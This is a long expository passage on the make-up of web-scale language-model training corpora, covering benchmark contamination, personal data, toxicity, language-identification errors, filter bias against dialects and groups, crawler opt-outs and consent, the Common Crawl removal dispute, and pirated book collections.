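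Elazar and colleagues checked 82 test sets against four corpora. For 67 of them, each corpus contained less than 5% of the test items. The overlap for the other 15 varies greatly between corpora. RedPajama contains every item of COPA, a test of cause and effect, and 67% of RTE, while C4 contains less than 1% of either. One likely reason is that RedPajama includes files from the code-sharing site GitHub, where Dodge and colleagues had found copies of both tests.

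Quality filters can worsen benchmark contamination. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) planted 35 test items among 99,965 ordinary pages from FineWeb, then ranked all 100,000 documents with four quality classifiers. DCLM's classifier put every item from MMLU and from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, in the top 5%. Keeping only that top 5% would retain all of these items and multiply their share of the corpus by 20. DCLM's actual cut-off, which keeps about the top 10%, would multiply it by about 10.

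The rankings follow from how the classifiers were trained. DCLM's classifier, which favours short questions with direct answers, and FineWeb-Edu's, which favours teaching material, both ranked the test items highly. The team's own classifier, trained on ratings of accuracy, clarity and general usefulness, did not move them far up the ranking. The experiment was small, and it presented each item with its solution as a separate document. On the web, a test question may appear in the middle of a long page, where it would probably affect a classifier's score less.

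Godey and colleagues also searched for MMLU questions in the training data of two generations of OLMo, a series of models whose data is public. They found 1% of the questions in the first generation's data and 24% in the second's, which included text from DCLM. Some matches are false positives, such as "Which of the following statements is true?", which could come from any quiz.

The effect of contamination on scores is harder to measure. OLMo-2 scored 6.2 points higher on the MMLU questions found in its training data than on the rest, but the nine other models compared also did better on those questions, by 3.8 to 8.5 points. The questions may be easier, or so common online that every model has seen them. A comparison on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the right continuation of a text, is more informative. On items whose text appeared in OLMo-2's training data, a small OLMo-2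 model scored 4.3 points above its average for items from the same source, while seven other models scored 0.5 to 2.6 points above theirs.

The team then deliberately contaminated a model by adding test sets to the last stage of its training. The test sets had to make up 16% of that stage's data before the model matched Qwen-2-7B, a strong model of similar size, and even at 75% it did not answer everything correctly. The model also improved by up to 17 points on a medical test the team had left out, so part of the benefit came from training on similar questions. Scattered copies of test data in a corpus of trillions of tokens probably have a much smaller effect, though even a few points can change how models rank.

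### Duplicates, personal data and toxic text

Elazar and colleagues measured duplicates, personal data and toxic language in all ten corpora. The table covers seven of them. mC4-en is the English part of mC4, a multilingual successor to C4, and OSCAR also comes from Common Crawl. OpenWebText contains pages that Reddit users linked to, and peS2o consists of academic papers.

| Corpus | Exact duplicates | Email addresses per million tokens | Phone numbers per million tokens | Toxic documents, by classifier | Toxic documents, by word list |
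|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0% | 50 | 128 | 5.8% | 0.01% |
| mC4-en | Under 0.01% | 74 | 1,505 | 6.1% | 0.15% |
| OSCAR | 38% | 132 | 225 | 9.6% | 9.0% |
| The Pile | 66% | 70 | 133 | 8.3% | 7.7% |
| RedPajama | 49% | 34 | 69 | 10.3% | 7.9% |
| OpenWebText | 0% | 47 | 69 | 16.5% | 13.8% |
| peS2o | Under 0.5% | 9 | 5 | 9.6% | 17.0% |

The duplicates are documents whose whole text is identical to another's. The Pile's makers deliberately repeated some sources, which explains much of its high figure. OSCAR's duplicates are mostly standard website text, such as 1.8 million copies of a notice that begins "In order to login you must be registered". C4 has no exact duplicates, but Elazar and colleagues found near-duplicates by looking for suspiciously common document lengths. One group came from a phone-number lookup site that produced the same page for many numbers.

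To find personal data, the researchers searched for text patterns typical of email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet. They then checked up to 100 matches of each kind by hand and reduced the totals in line with the share that were real. In C4, 92 of 100 phone number matches were real, so 21.4 million matches became an estimated 19.7 million phone numbers. C4 also contains about 7.6 million email addresses. The search was less accurate for IP addresses, with only 56 of 100 matches in C4 being real, because software version numbers such as 10.0.0.163 have the same format.

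The rates in the table are the estimated totals divided by each corpus's token count. Elazar and colleagues published different rates for C4, mC4-en and OSCAR, apparently because they mixed up the three token counts. Their conclusion that mC4-en has the most personal data for its size holds for phone numbers, but OSCAR has more email addresses per token.

These totals count appearances rather than people. Many of the numbers and addresses belong to shops or public offices, and one number may appear on thousands of pages. The search also leaves out names, home addresses and medical details, which have no fixed format, and its phone number pattern works best for North America. The figures are a poor measure of harm to privacy, but they show that ordinary filtering leaves millions of contact details in a corpus, where a model can memorise them.

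The two measures of toxic text differ most for C4. C4 had already been filtered with a blocklist, so a second word list matches little, but the classifier, which scores whole sentences, still flags 5.8% of documents. Some of these may be hostile passages that contain no listed word, and others are surely false positives.

The high figures for academic papers are probably due to their length. Elazar and colleagues counted a document as toxic if it contained at least one flagged sentence or listed word. If a classifier wrongly flags one sentence in a thousand, it will flag 1% of harmless documents with ten sentences and 18% of those with 200. The median document has 4,582 tokens in peS2o and 227 in C4, so the percentages are weak evidence of which corpus is more toxic.

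### Text in the wrong language

Audits have found that much of the text collected for small languages is in another language or is not language at all. For *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers to read about 100 lines from each of 205 single-language collections in five multilingual datasets. The volunteers found no correct sentences in 15 collections, and fewer than half the sentences were usable in 87, including those 15.

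Much of the mC4 text labeled as Shona, a language of Zimbabwe, was in Kinyarwanda, a related language. Much of the text labeled as Hawaiian was in Twi, a language of Ghana that is not closely related to Hawaiian. These mistakes happen when a language-identification program does not support a language and labels the text as whichever supported language looks most similar.

Even a very accurate language identification program will collect mostly wrong pages if the language is rare enough. Suppose a crawl has a billion pages, of which 10,000 are in one small language. A program that recognises 95% of those pages, and mislabels one in 10,000 of the others as that language, will collect 9,500 correct pages and about 100,000 wrong ones, so more than 90% of the collection will be in the wrong language.

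Averages weighted by size hide this problem because large languages dominate them. Kreutzer and colleagues found that 72% of mC4's sentences were correct when every sampled language counted equally, and 93% when languages were weighted by size. They deliberately sampled many of the smallest collections, so the 72% figure is too low for mC4 as a whole, but it is closer to what a speaker of a small language would find.

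Stricter filtering improves quality but discards much of the correct data. The researchers applied a better language-identification program to the poorest collections in CCAligned, a dataset of translated sentence pairs. The correct share of its Lingala collection rose from 8% to 80%, but the filter removed half of the correct sentences and left about 3,000 of the original 22,000 sentences.

Language identification programs still perform poorly on web text. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had volunteers label 373,230 lines, most of them from Common Crawl, in 109 languages, and tested eight programs on them. The table gives four of the results as F1 scores. F1 combines the share of a program's labels that are right with the share of each language's text that it finds, and a perfect score is 100.

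| Program | Professionally translated text | Web text |
|---|---|---|
| CLD2 | 87.8 | 79.3 |
| fastText | 92.2 | 72.6 |
| GlotLID | 96.5 | 68.6 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 | 68.0 |

Each score covers only the languages that the program supports, and the two columns cover different sets of languages, so not all of the drop is due to the web text. But performance on the web may be even worse than these scores suggest. People could not search billions of pages for a rare language, so the researchers used existing programs, including three of those they tested, to find candidate pages. Text that none of those programs recognised had little chance of getting into the test. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues acknowledge this as a key limitation. It particularly affects languages for which the programs were trained mainly on Bible translations, because they may miss everyday writing.

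### Machine-written text

Web corpora contained machine-written text long before chatbots. Google machine-translates foreign patents into English, and more than a tenth of the patents that Dodge and colleagues found in C4 came from offices that require another language, such as those of Japan, China and South Korea. This is an upper limit on the machine-translated share, because some applicants also file their own English version. For older patents, software had to extract the text from scanned pages before translation, so the English may contain errors from both steps.

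Text from language models has since become far more common. In 2025 the marketing firm Graphite ran a commercial detector on 65,000 English articles from Common Crawl, published between January 2020 and May 2025. The share of new articles that the detector classed as mostly AI-written reached about half by late 2024, then levelled off. The detector also flagged about 4% of articles from before ChatGPT's release, nearly all of which people must have written, so false alarms explain only a small part of the total.

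The share of AI-written text in a training corpus may be quite different from the share Graphite found. Graphite sampled only articles, which marketers produce in bulk, and counted them by publication date. A Common Crawl snapshot also contains forums, shops and many pages from earlier years. Quality filters then change the mixture, possibly in favour of AI-written text, which tends to be fluent and well organised. Detectors are also less reliable when a person has edited the text or when it comes from a newer model than those used to build the detector.

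### Abuse images in LAION-5B

The most serious discovery concerned the images listed in LAION-5B, a larger successor to LAION-400M. The dataset contains 5.8 billion web addresses of captioned images, all taken from Common Crawl's pages, and developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Nobody had looked at most of the images, and an audit of the captions could not have revealed what the images showed. Elazar and colleagues' classifier flagged only about 1% of the English captions as toxic.

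In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained 3,226 entries that he suspected led to child sexual abuse material. He first used Microsoft's PhotoDNA to check images that LAION's own software had rated as probably unsafe. PhotoDNA reduces a picture to a code that stays nearly the same if someone resizes or compresses the picture, then compares the code with those of known abuse images. Thiel also searched for pictures similar to the matches. The researchers did not view the material themselves but sent suspected matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is allowed to examine such images. Outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them.

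The true number was probably higher, because many of the links no longer worked by the time of the check and PhotoDNA detects only images that investigators have already recorded. The known cases were fewer than one entry in a million, so a random sample of 100,000 images would most likely have contained none. Thiel could find them only because he had a list of known images to check against.

LAION, the German nonprofit behind the dataset, withdrew it the same month. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion entries. To make it, LAION compared its links and image codes with lists from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 entries, including the 1,008 confirmed ones. It could not remove them from copies that people had already downloaded, or undo the training of models that had used the images.

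## Whose text the filters remove

A released corpus does not include the pages that its builders filtered out. A filter's purpose is a poor guide to what those pages contained, because a rule meant for obscene pages removes every page that matches it, obscene or not. Researchers therefore need the text from before and after filtering. They have both for C4, because Dodge and colleagues released copies with and without the blocklist applied.

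### What C4's blocklist removed

The blocklist was originally made to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. C4 used it to remove every page that contained a listed word. This removed 7.6% of the documents and 21% of the tokens that had passed the other filters. The share of tokens was higher because the removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with 430 for the rest.

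Chance alone could produce such a difference in length. Suppose that one word in 10,000 is on the list and that listed words occur at random. A document of *n* words then passes the filter with probability 0.9999^*n*. The filter would remove 4% of documents with 430 words, 13% of those with 1,400 and 63% of those with 10,000. In practice, listed words cluster on certain pages, but a long medical handbook is still more likely to contain one than a short leaflet on the same subject.

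Dodge and colleagues used software to sort 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Some others contained hate speech, while others covered medicine, law, politics, religion and infant care. The 31% is approximate because a health cluster may include some pornography and a largely sexual cluster may include some harmless pages.

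They also searched for 22 sets of words for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and measured how strongly each was associated with removal. Their measure, pointwise mutual information, is

PMI = ln(P(mention and removal) ÷ (P(mention) × P(removal)))

The score is zero if the filter removes pages containing the word at the average rate, and 0.69 if it removes them twice as often. Words for sexual orientations, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had the highest scores. The researchers then read a sample of 50 removed documents and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be neither sexual nor offensive. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. With so few documents, either percentage could be off by more than ten points.

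### Removal by dialect

Dodge and colleagues estimated each document's dialect with a model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets, combining the tweets' locations with census data on race and ethnicity. The model gives each document a probability for each of four varieties of English, and Dodge's team assigned the document to the most probable one.

| Variety of English | Share removed by the blocklist | Share of the documents in C4 |
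|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | About 2% |

These labels are unreliable for individual documents. For *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of African American English read texts from C4 that the same model had classed as African American. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts the model gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The 42% therefore applies to pages whose words resemble tweets from Black neighbourhoods, and the rate for African American English itself could be higher or lower.

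Other evidence suggests that the blocklist did remove real dialect. Deas and colleagues used a second program to detect grammatical features, such as the missing "is" in "he running", and it found each feature less often in C4 than in the version without the blocklist. The blocklist also removed many texts that the readers considered stereotyped or unsuitable for a model to imitate, though the readers seldom agreed on either judgement. They still rated 29% of the remaining texts unsuitable, partly because writers had disguised listed words with asterisks or new spellings.

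Even without the blocklist, the model assigned only 0.11% of C4's documents to African American English, so the blocklist is not the main reason that the corpus has so little of the dialect. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than filtering, because transcripts of everyday speech are rare online.

Dodge and colleagues expect models to work less well for people whose writing is missing. This is plausible, but neither team tested it by training models with and without the removed text.

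### The preferences of quality classifiers

Trained quality filters give higher scores to text that resembles their examples of good writing. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter OpenAI had described for GPT-3. They trained it to distinguish random Common Crawl pages from a group made up of books, Wikipedia and pages linked from Reddit. A text's score is the probability that it belongs to that group. The researchers ran the filter on 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 US high schools, then compared average scores with census and school data for 968 of the schools.

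Larger schools and those in urban, educated and wealthy areas scored higher. With the other factors held constant, each of these differences went with about one extra percentage point:

- 14 percentage points more of the county's population living in urban areas
- 17 percentage points more adults with a university degree
- homes worth twice as much
- four times as many students

Each effect is small, but they add up. By the published coefficients, a school in a fully urban county would score about 12 points higher than one of the same size in a fully rural county where the share of graduates is 50 percentage points lower and homes are worth a quarter as much. Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject made a bigger difference. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food.

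The scores were also a poor measure of other kinds of quality. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in the filter's scores between news sites that fact-checkers rated reliable and those they rated unreliable. For essays from an English exam, the question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected 10.3 million websites with a page describing their owner and tested ten filters on them. If a developer used a GPT-3-style classifier to remove the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, 33% of the pages by home inspectors and 24% of those by realtors would be removed. If the developer kept only the top tenth, 38% of the pages by news correspondents would stay. Subject again had more influence than most other factors.

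Filters meant only to select English removed pages associated with some regions more often than others. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of these pages contained names that the program misidentified as another language, while others included a translation. Contrary to expectation, the filters generally favoured pages by individuals over those by organisations, and a country's scores were not significantly related to its economic output.

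Filters can also change which people a corpus mentions. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested seven filters on Common Crawl pages that mentioned people listed in Wikidata, a public database. The table gives the share of mentions that four of the filters removed. "Postcolonial" is the study's term for people from former colonies and for minorities such as African Americans.

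| Filter | Western men | Western women | Postcolonial men | Postcolonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist, applied to sentences | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier (fastText) | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier's conclusion that filtering affects women most holds for C4's blocklist and most of the toxicity classifiers. But the two quality filters removed far more text than these did, and a larger share of the mentions of men than of women.

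### Educational classifiers and languages other than English

Newer filters, such as the one used for FineWeb-Edu, select for educational value, which narrows the range of writing further. Deas and colleagues used the same unreliable dialect model to class documents from both datasets, and it labeled 0.03% of a FineWeb sample as African American English but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu documents. They also tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on equal numbers of web pages classed as African American and White-aligned English. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the African American English pages.

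These scores depend on style as well as content. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49 out of 5, and about 6 to 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas. Some of the increase may be deserved, since a rewrite can also remove clutter and make a page clearer.

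The classifier's generous scores may come partly from the language model whose ratings it was trained to imitate. Human raters scored 100 documents an average of 0.77 points lower than a similar model did. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose these documents because their scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

Developers have applied the same approach to other languages. In *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), an educational classifier for Arabic kept fewer words than a fastText filter (137 billion against 171 billion) but produced a more accurate model. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) also evaluates filters by training small models on the text they keep. These tests measure average benchmark accuracy, so they do not show which Arabic dialects or regions lost the most text.

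### The case for removal and its costs

Filtering clearly improves model quality. In the DCLM tests, for example, DCLM-Baseline beat C4 by roughly ten points. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) confirms that quality classifiers reliably improve benchmark results, but attributes this mainly to removing bad pages rather than to matching the reference texts more closely. If so, developers may be able to discard junk without being so strict about style.

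The advantage may also shrink as training budgets grow. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026), models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on an unfiltered sample of Common Crawl than on any of five filtered versions. The sample had only 670 million tokens, so the models trained on it repeatedly. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for DCLM's full pool of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would overtake text selected by one common set of filters at a training budget of about 10^30 operations. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs, and their biggest experiment used a pool 24,000 times smaller than DCLM's. The result gives some reason to think discarded text is useful, but it does not yet justify training without filters.

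For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered versions of C4 and the Pile. Toxicity filters made the models produce less toxic text, but also made them worse at recognising it and at answering questions. Quality filters improved question answering but increased toxic output. Raising quality and reducing toxicity conflict partly because good writing can contain offensive language. Of the Pile's sources, books scored high on both quality and toxicity.

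Legal risk is another reason to filter. Possessing child sexual abuse images, such as those LAION-5B linked to, is a crime in many countries, so developers cannot keep them to make a dataset more representative.

The best evidence that filtering can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing text related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed documents containing at least two terms from a specialist list, which made up 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models knew much less about the subject, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Further training on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text did not restore most of the knowledge.

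A second version of the filter, used in the last stage of training, added a classifier that reviewed each document the word list had flagged. This cut the share removed from 9.4% to 5.0%, and the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training. Dodge and colleagues advise against blocklists for web corpora because a word's meaning depends on its context, and a second check like this answers part of their objection.

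### Alternatives to deletion

Corpus builders can publish scores for each document and let users choose which to keep. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) scores every document separately for educational value, science and technology content, and toxicity. It avoids a single quality score because it found "text quality" too ambiguous to rate consistently. A small change in the cut-off can greatly change how much text is kept. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), FineWeb-Edu keeps 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens at a minimum score of 3, and would keep 5.4 trillion at a minimum of 2.

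Developers can also tag toxic text instead of removing it. Stranisci and Hardmeier report that Meta did this for Llama 3 and used the tags at a later stage. Tagging keeps harmless pages that a filter would wrongly remove, but the model still learns from the toxic ones.

A third option is to restrict the model after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with circuit breaking, which disrupts a trained model's internal processing of harmful material. The two methods worked about equally well at first, but further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breaking. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model this way, so filtering the data gives such models more lasting protection. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also check the model's inputs and outputs. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone includes in a question,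 a weakness that circuit breaking does not share. Combining the methods gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the missing information.

The studies of dialects, occupations and regions mostly treat removing a page as a loss to the people it represents. But Lucy and colleagues point out that some authors would rather have their work left out, because they never consented to its use or believe that using it infringes their copyright.

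## Where the text came from and on what terms it was taken

Corpora rarely record whether an author agreed to the use of a text, or even who the author was. Most of that information is lost before the text reaches the finished corpus.

### One article, four layers of provenance

Suppose a vet writes an article for a smallholders' magazine on keeping hens through the winter. She keeps the copyright and lets the magazine publish the article on its website. Common Crawl fetches the page in April 2019, and most of the text passes Google's filters and ends up in C4.

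| Layer | Who controls it | What the record contains | What does not reach the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | The vet | Her agreement with the magazine | The agreement, which stays in the magazine's files |
| Publishing site | The magazine | Byline, date, copyright notice and a separate page of terms | Any link between the article and the terms page |
| Crawl | Common Crawl | The page's HTML, its address and the time of the fetch | The HTML, including any tag that names a licence |
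| Derived corpus | Google | The remaining text, the address and the time of the fetch | |

C4's punctuation rule would delete both the byline and a notice such as "© 2019 Smallholder Monthly", since neither ends with a full stop. A reader of C4 could follow the address to the magazine and find the vet's name, if the page still exists. But if another site had copied the article and deduplication had kept that copy, the address would lead to the wrong publisher.

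The Allen Institute for AI distributes its copies of C4 under ODC-BY, an open licence for databases. The licence covers the collection as a whole but not the individual texts, because the institute cannot license rights it does not hold. The vet gave the magazine permission to publish her article, but she gave no permission to Common Crawl, Google or the Allen Institute. Someone who downloads C4 therefore has the institute's permission to copy the collection, but needs the vet's permission or an exception in copyright law to copy her article.

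Licence labels are often missing or wrong even for smaller datasets. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, traced the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets, mostly for adapting models after pretraining. It reported licence omission rates above 70% and error rates above 50% on popular hosting sites. Errors arise easily when someone combines several datasets, uploads the result and picks a licence without checking the licences of the originals.

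### What robots.txt can and cannot express

A website can ask crawlers to stay away with a robots.txt file. These two lines ask CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, not to fetch any page:

```
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

A website owner can use robots.txt to set rules for individual crawlers or close only some directories. The format, which dates from the mid-1990s, specifies who may fetch a page, not what they may do with it. An owner who blocks Common Crawl's CCBot to keep articles out of AI training also keeps them from linguists and historians who use the archive. To allow search but refuse training, an owner must know a company's crawler names, and the company must use a different one for each purpose. In *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), the Data Provenance Initiative found that 4.5% of websites blocked "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", names that Anthropic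 said it did not use, but did not block its actual crawler, ClaudeBot.

Robots.txt rules apply to the site that publishes a work, not to the work itself. A vet who writes an article for a magazine can't edit the magazine's robots.txt, and the magazine can't edit the robots.txt of a site that has copied the article.

A website's terms of service can be far more specific than its robots.txt file, for example by allowing only non-commercial use, but most crawlers ignore the terms. The two often conflict. Longpre and colleagues examined the websites that supplied the most text to C4 and found that 35.1% of the tokens came from sites whose terms prohibited crawling but whose robots.txt contained no restrictions.

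Newer formats let sites specify how their content may be used. In 2025 Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for other sites, introduced Content Signals, which add a line such as "Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no" to robots.txt. A crawler can ignore the line, but it may have legal force in the European Union. EU copyright law allows anyone, including commercial developers, to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rightholder has reserved that use in a machine-readable way.

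### How many sites refuse

Longpre and colleagues studied the websites behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They took the 2,000 sites that supplied the most tokens to each corpus, 3,950 different sites in all, and a random 10,000 of the 10.1 million sites that all three corpora share. For each site they collected monthly copies of robots.txt and the terms of service, dated January 2016 to April 2024, from the Internet Archive. They counted a site's tokens as restricted if its robots.txt completely blocked at least one of seven organisations: five AI developers, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive.

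Restricted tokens rose from about 1% of the three corpora in mid-2023 to 5–7% in April 2024. Among the largest sources, the share rose in a year from under 3% to 20–33%, and among news sites in that group, from 3% to nearly 45%. The sharp rise began when OpenAI and Google published names that sites could use to refuse AI training.

These figures overstate what a builder who relies on Common Crawl would lose, because a site counts as restricted even if it blocks only OpenAI. Among C4's largest sources, sites with 25.9% of the tokens blocked OpenAI and sites with 13.3% blocked Common Crawl. Sites with only 1.0% of the tokens blocked Google's search crawler, which suggests that few owners wanted to disappear from search results.

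The terms of service were more restrictive, limiting crawling or AI use for an estimated 43% of C4's tokens, 53% of RefinedWeb's and 52% of Dolma's. The margins of error are about 15 percentage points either way for C4 and Dolma and 30 for RefinedWeb, because a small random sample has to represent millions of sites of very different sizes.

Later studies report very different rates of blocking, mainly because they examine different sites. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 9.5% of the websites it examined blocked CCBot and 4.0% blocked Google's search crawler. It also found news outlets that blocked every popular AI crawler except the one run by a company they had a licensing agreement with.

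The newest measurement is from October 2026. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) started with every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain recorded in recent Common Crawl snapshots, of which 3.4 million were reachable. The share of sites that refused AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

| Date | Sites examined | Type of refusal | Share | Source |
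|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 2,000 largest sources of each corpus | Full block on at least one of seven organisations | 26.5% | Longpre and colleagues |
| April 2024 | Random sites found in all three corpora | The same | 3.4% | Longpre and colleagues |
| August 2024 | 1,000 most popular websites | Block on OpenAI's GPTBot | 35.7% | PPC Land |
| 2025 | Websites of varying popularity | Block on CCBot | 9.5% | *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* |
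| October 2026 | 3.4 million sites in five countries | Any machine-readable or written refusal of AI training | 0.70 to 3.82% | Lawenda |
| October 2026 | Random sample of registered Slovak domains | The same | 4.30% | Lawenda |

In the five countries, sites on a widely used popularity list were 3.6 to 13 times as likely to opt out as other sites.

Lists of sites taken from Common Crawl also miss many refusals, since a site that blocks CCBot rarely gets into the archive. Lawenda measured this with 10,000 domains drawn at random from the complete Slovak registry. Among reachable sites, 2.94% of those in the recent snapshots opted out, compared with 4.78% of those missing from them. Nearly all of the difference came from sites that blocked CCBot. Longpre and colleagues mostly avoided this problem because they began with sites that Common Crawl had crawled before refusals became widespread.

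A refusal may not be the site owner's decision. One e-commerce platform, Shoptet, accounts for 78% of the Czech opt-outs. Its default settings allow search and refuse AI training, and archived copies of its shops' files suggest that it introduced these defaults in August or September 2026. Without those shops, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%. Across the platforms Lawenda examined, 60 to 95% of sites had an opt-out when it was on by default, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to switch it on. It is legally unsettled whether a platform's default counts as the rightholder's choice. But a missing opt-out is equally poor evidence of consent, because most owners leave the settings alone.

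Obeying robots.txt changes the mix of text in a corpus as well as the amount. Lawenda cites a 2026 study by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues in which 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A corpus builder who obeys these files will therefore lose a larger share of reliable news than of misinformation.

Ponsford (2026) reports in *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping* that some publishers are also adding "search-only" contracts to their website terms and plan to sue AI companies that scrape their pages and do not pay. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) reports that about 340 local news outlets in the United States now restrict the archive, following larger publishers that feared AI companies would take their articles from its copies. These restrictions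 will make audits like *Consent in Crisis* harder to repeat, because such audits depend on the archive's old copies of robots.txt and terms pages.

### Why a refusal does not reach earlier snapshots

A crawler reads robots.txt when it visits, so a new rule affects only later visits. Common Crawl fetched C4's pages in April 2019, more than four years before OpenAI published the name GPTBot. The tokens that *Consent in Crisis* counts as restricted are still in every copy of C4, and models have already been trained on them. A site owner who wants pages removed after they have been collected has to ask whoever holds the copies.

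Common Crawl's handling of such requests became a public dispute on 4 November 2025, when The Atlantic published an investigation by Alex Reisner. According to PPC Land's summary, one of Reisner's two main accusations was that the archive held millions of articles from newspapers and magazines that charge readers, including the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and The Economist. CCBot had stored the full text because it doesn't run the scripts that hide articles from non-subscribers.

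The second was that Common Crawl had misled publishers about removals. In July 2023, The New York Times asked Common Crawl to remove its articles, and that November the newspaper said Common Crawl had complied, but Reisner found many of them still in the archive. The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers, made a similar request in July 2024. That December, Common Crawl's lawyer wrote that about 50% of the material had been removed. Reisner found no sign that anyone had altered the archive's content files since 2016. The search tool on Common Crawl's website returned "no captures" for nytimes.com in every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained its articles. The tool gave similarly false results for more than 1,000 other domains, and at least one publisher had relied on it to conclude that its articles were gone.

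Common Crawl replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), denying that it had lied to publishers. It said that CCBot identifies itself, obeys robots.txt, never logs in and does not evade access restrictions. Editing a published WARC file would break its integrity, so Common Crawl leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and hides them in its public tools and indexes. It also said that the search tool was never meant to confirm removals, and that it had never described removal as instantaneous or complete.

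The two sides mostly agree that CCBot receives what the publisher's server sends to any visitor, and that the archive contains articles the publisher meant to sell. They disagree about whether to call that going behind a paywall.

The reply supports Reisner's central finding on removals. If Common Crawl removes addresses from its indexes but leaves the files unchanged, anyone who downloads the files still gets the articles. That is hard to reconcile with the lawyer's statement that half of the material had been removed from "the data archive". That figure might refer to index entries, but Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, did not answer Reisner's question about where such figures came from. Common Crawl could publish replacement files without the articles, but it would then have to rebuild the indexes that point to positions within those files, and earlier downloads and derived corpora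 would not change.

The dispute has since led to a legal threat. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, reports that in June 2026 Digital Content Next, a trade body for American publishers, demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' protected articles and delete those it holds. Its lawyers argue that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime", so publishers should not have to ask to be excluded. Common Crawl declined to comment on the letter. It publishes a register of owners who have asked it not to crawl their sites, and one entry, from another trade body, covers more than 900 news websites.

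Baack had suggested that Common Crawl require its users to credit it, which would help publishers find out which models were trained on their articles. Skrenta told Reisner that he did not plan to, because policing how people use the data was not Common Crawl's job.

### Books from pirate libraries

Most of what the public knows about the books used in training comes from lawsuits. Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024, and the evidence showed that the company had built a central library of books and chosen training texts from it. According to Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* of June 2025, Anthropic downloaded copies it knew were pirated, at least five million from Library Genesis in June 2021 and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror in July 2022.

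Anthropic had earlier downloaded Books3, a collection of pirated books that was also part of the Pile. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025) says it contained over 196,000 books, while Authors Alliance's *Anthropic Wins on Fair Use for Training its LLMs* (2025) gives about 183,000. The lower figure probably leaves out books whose authors nobody could identify, since the files in Books3 had little besides their names to identify them.

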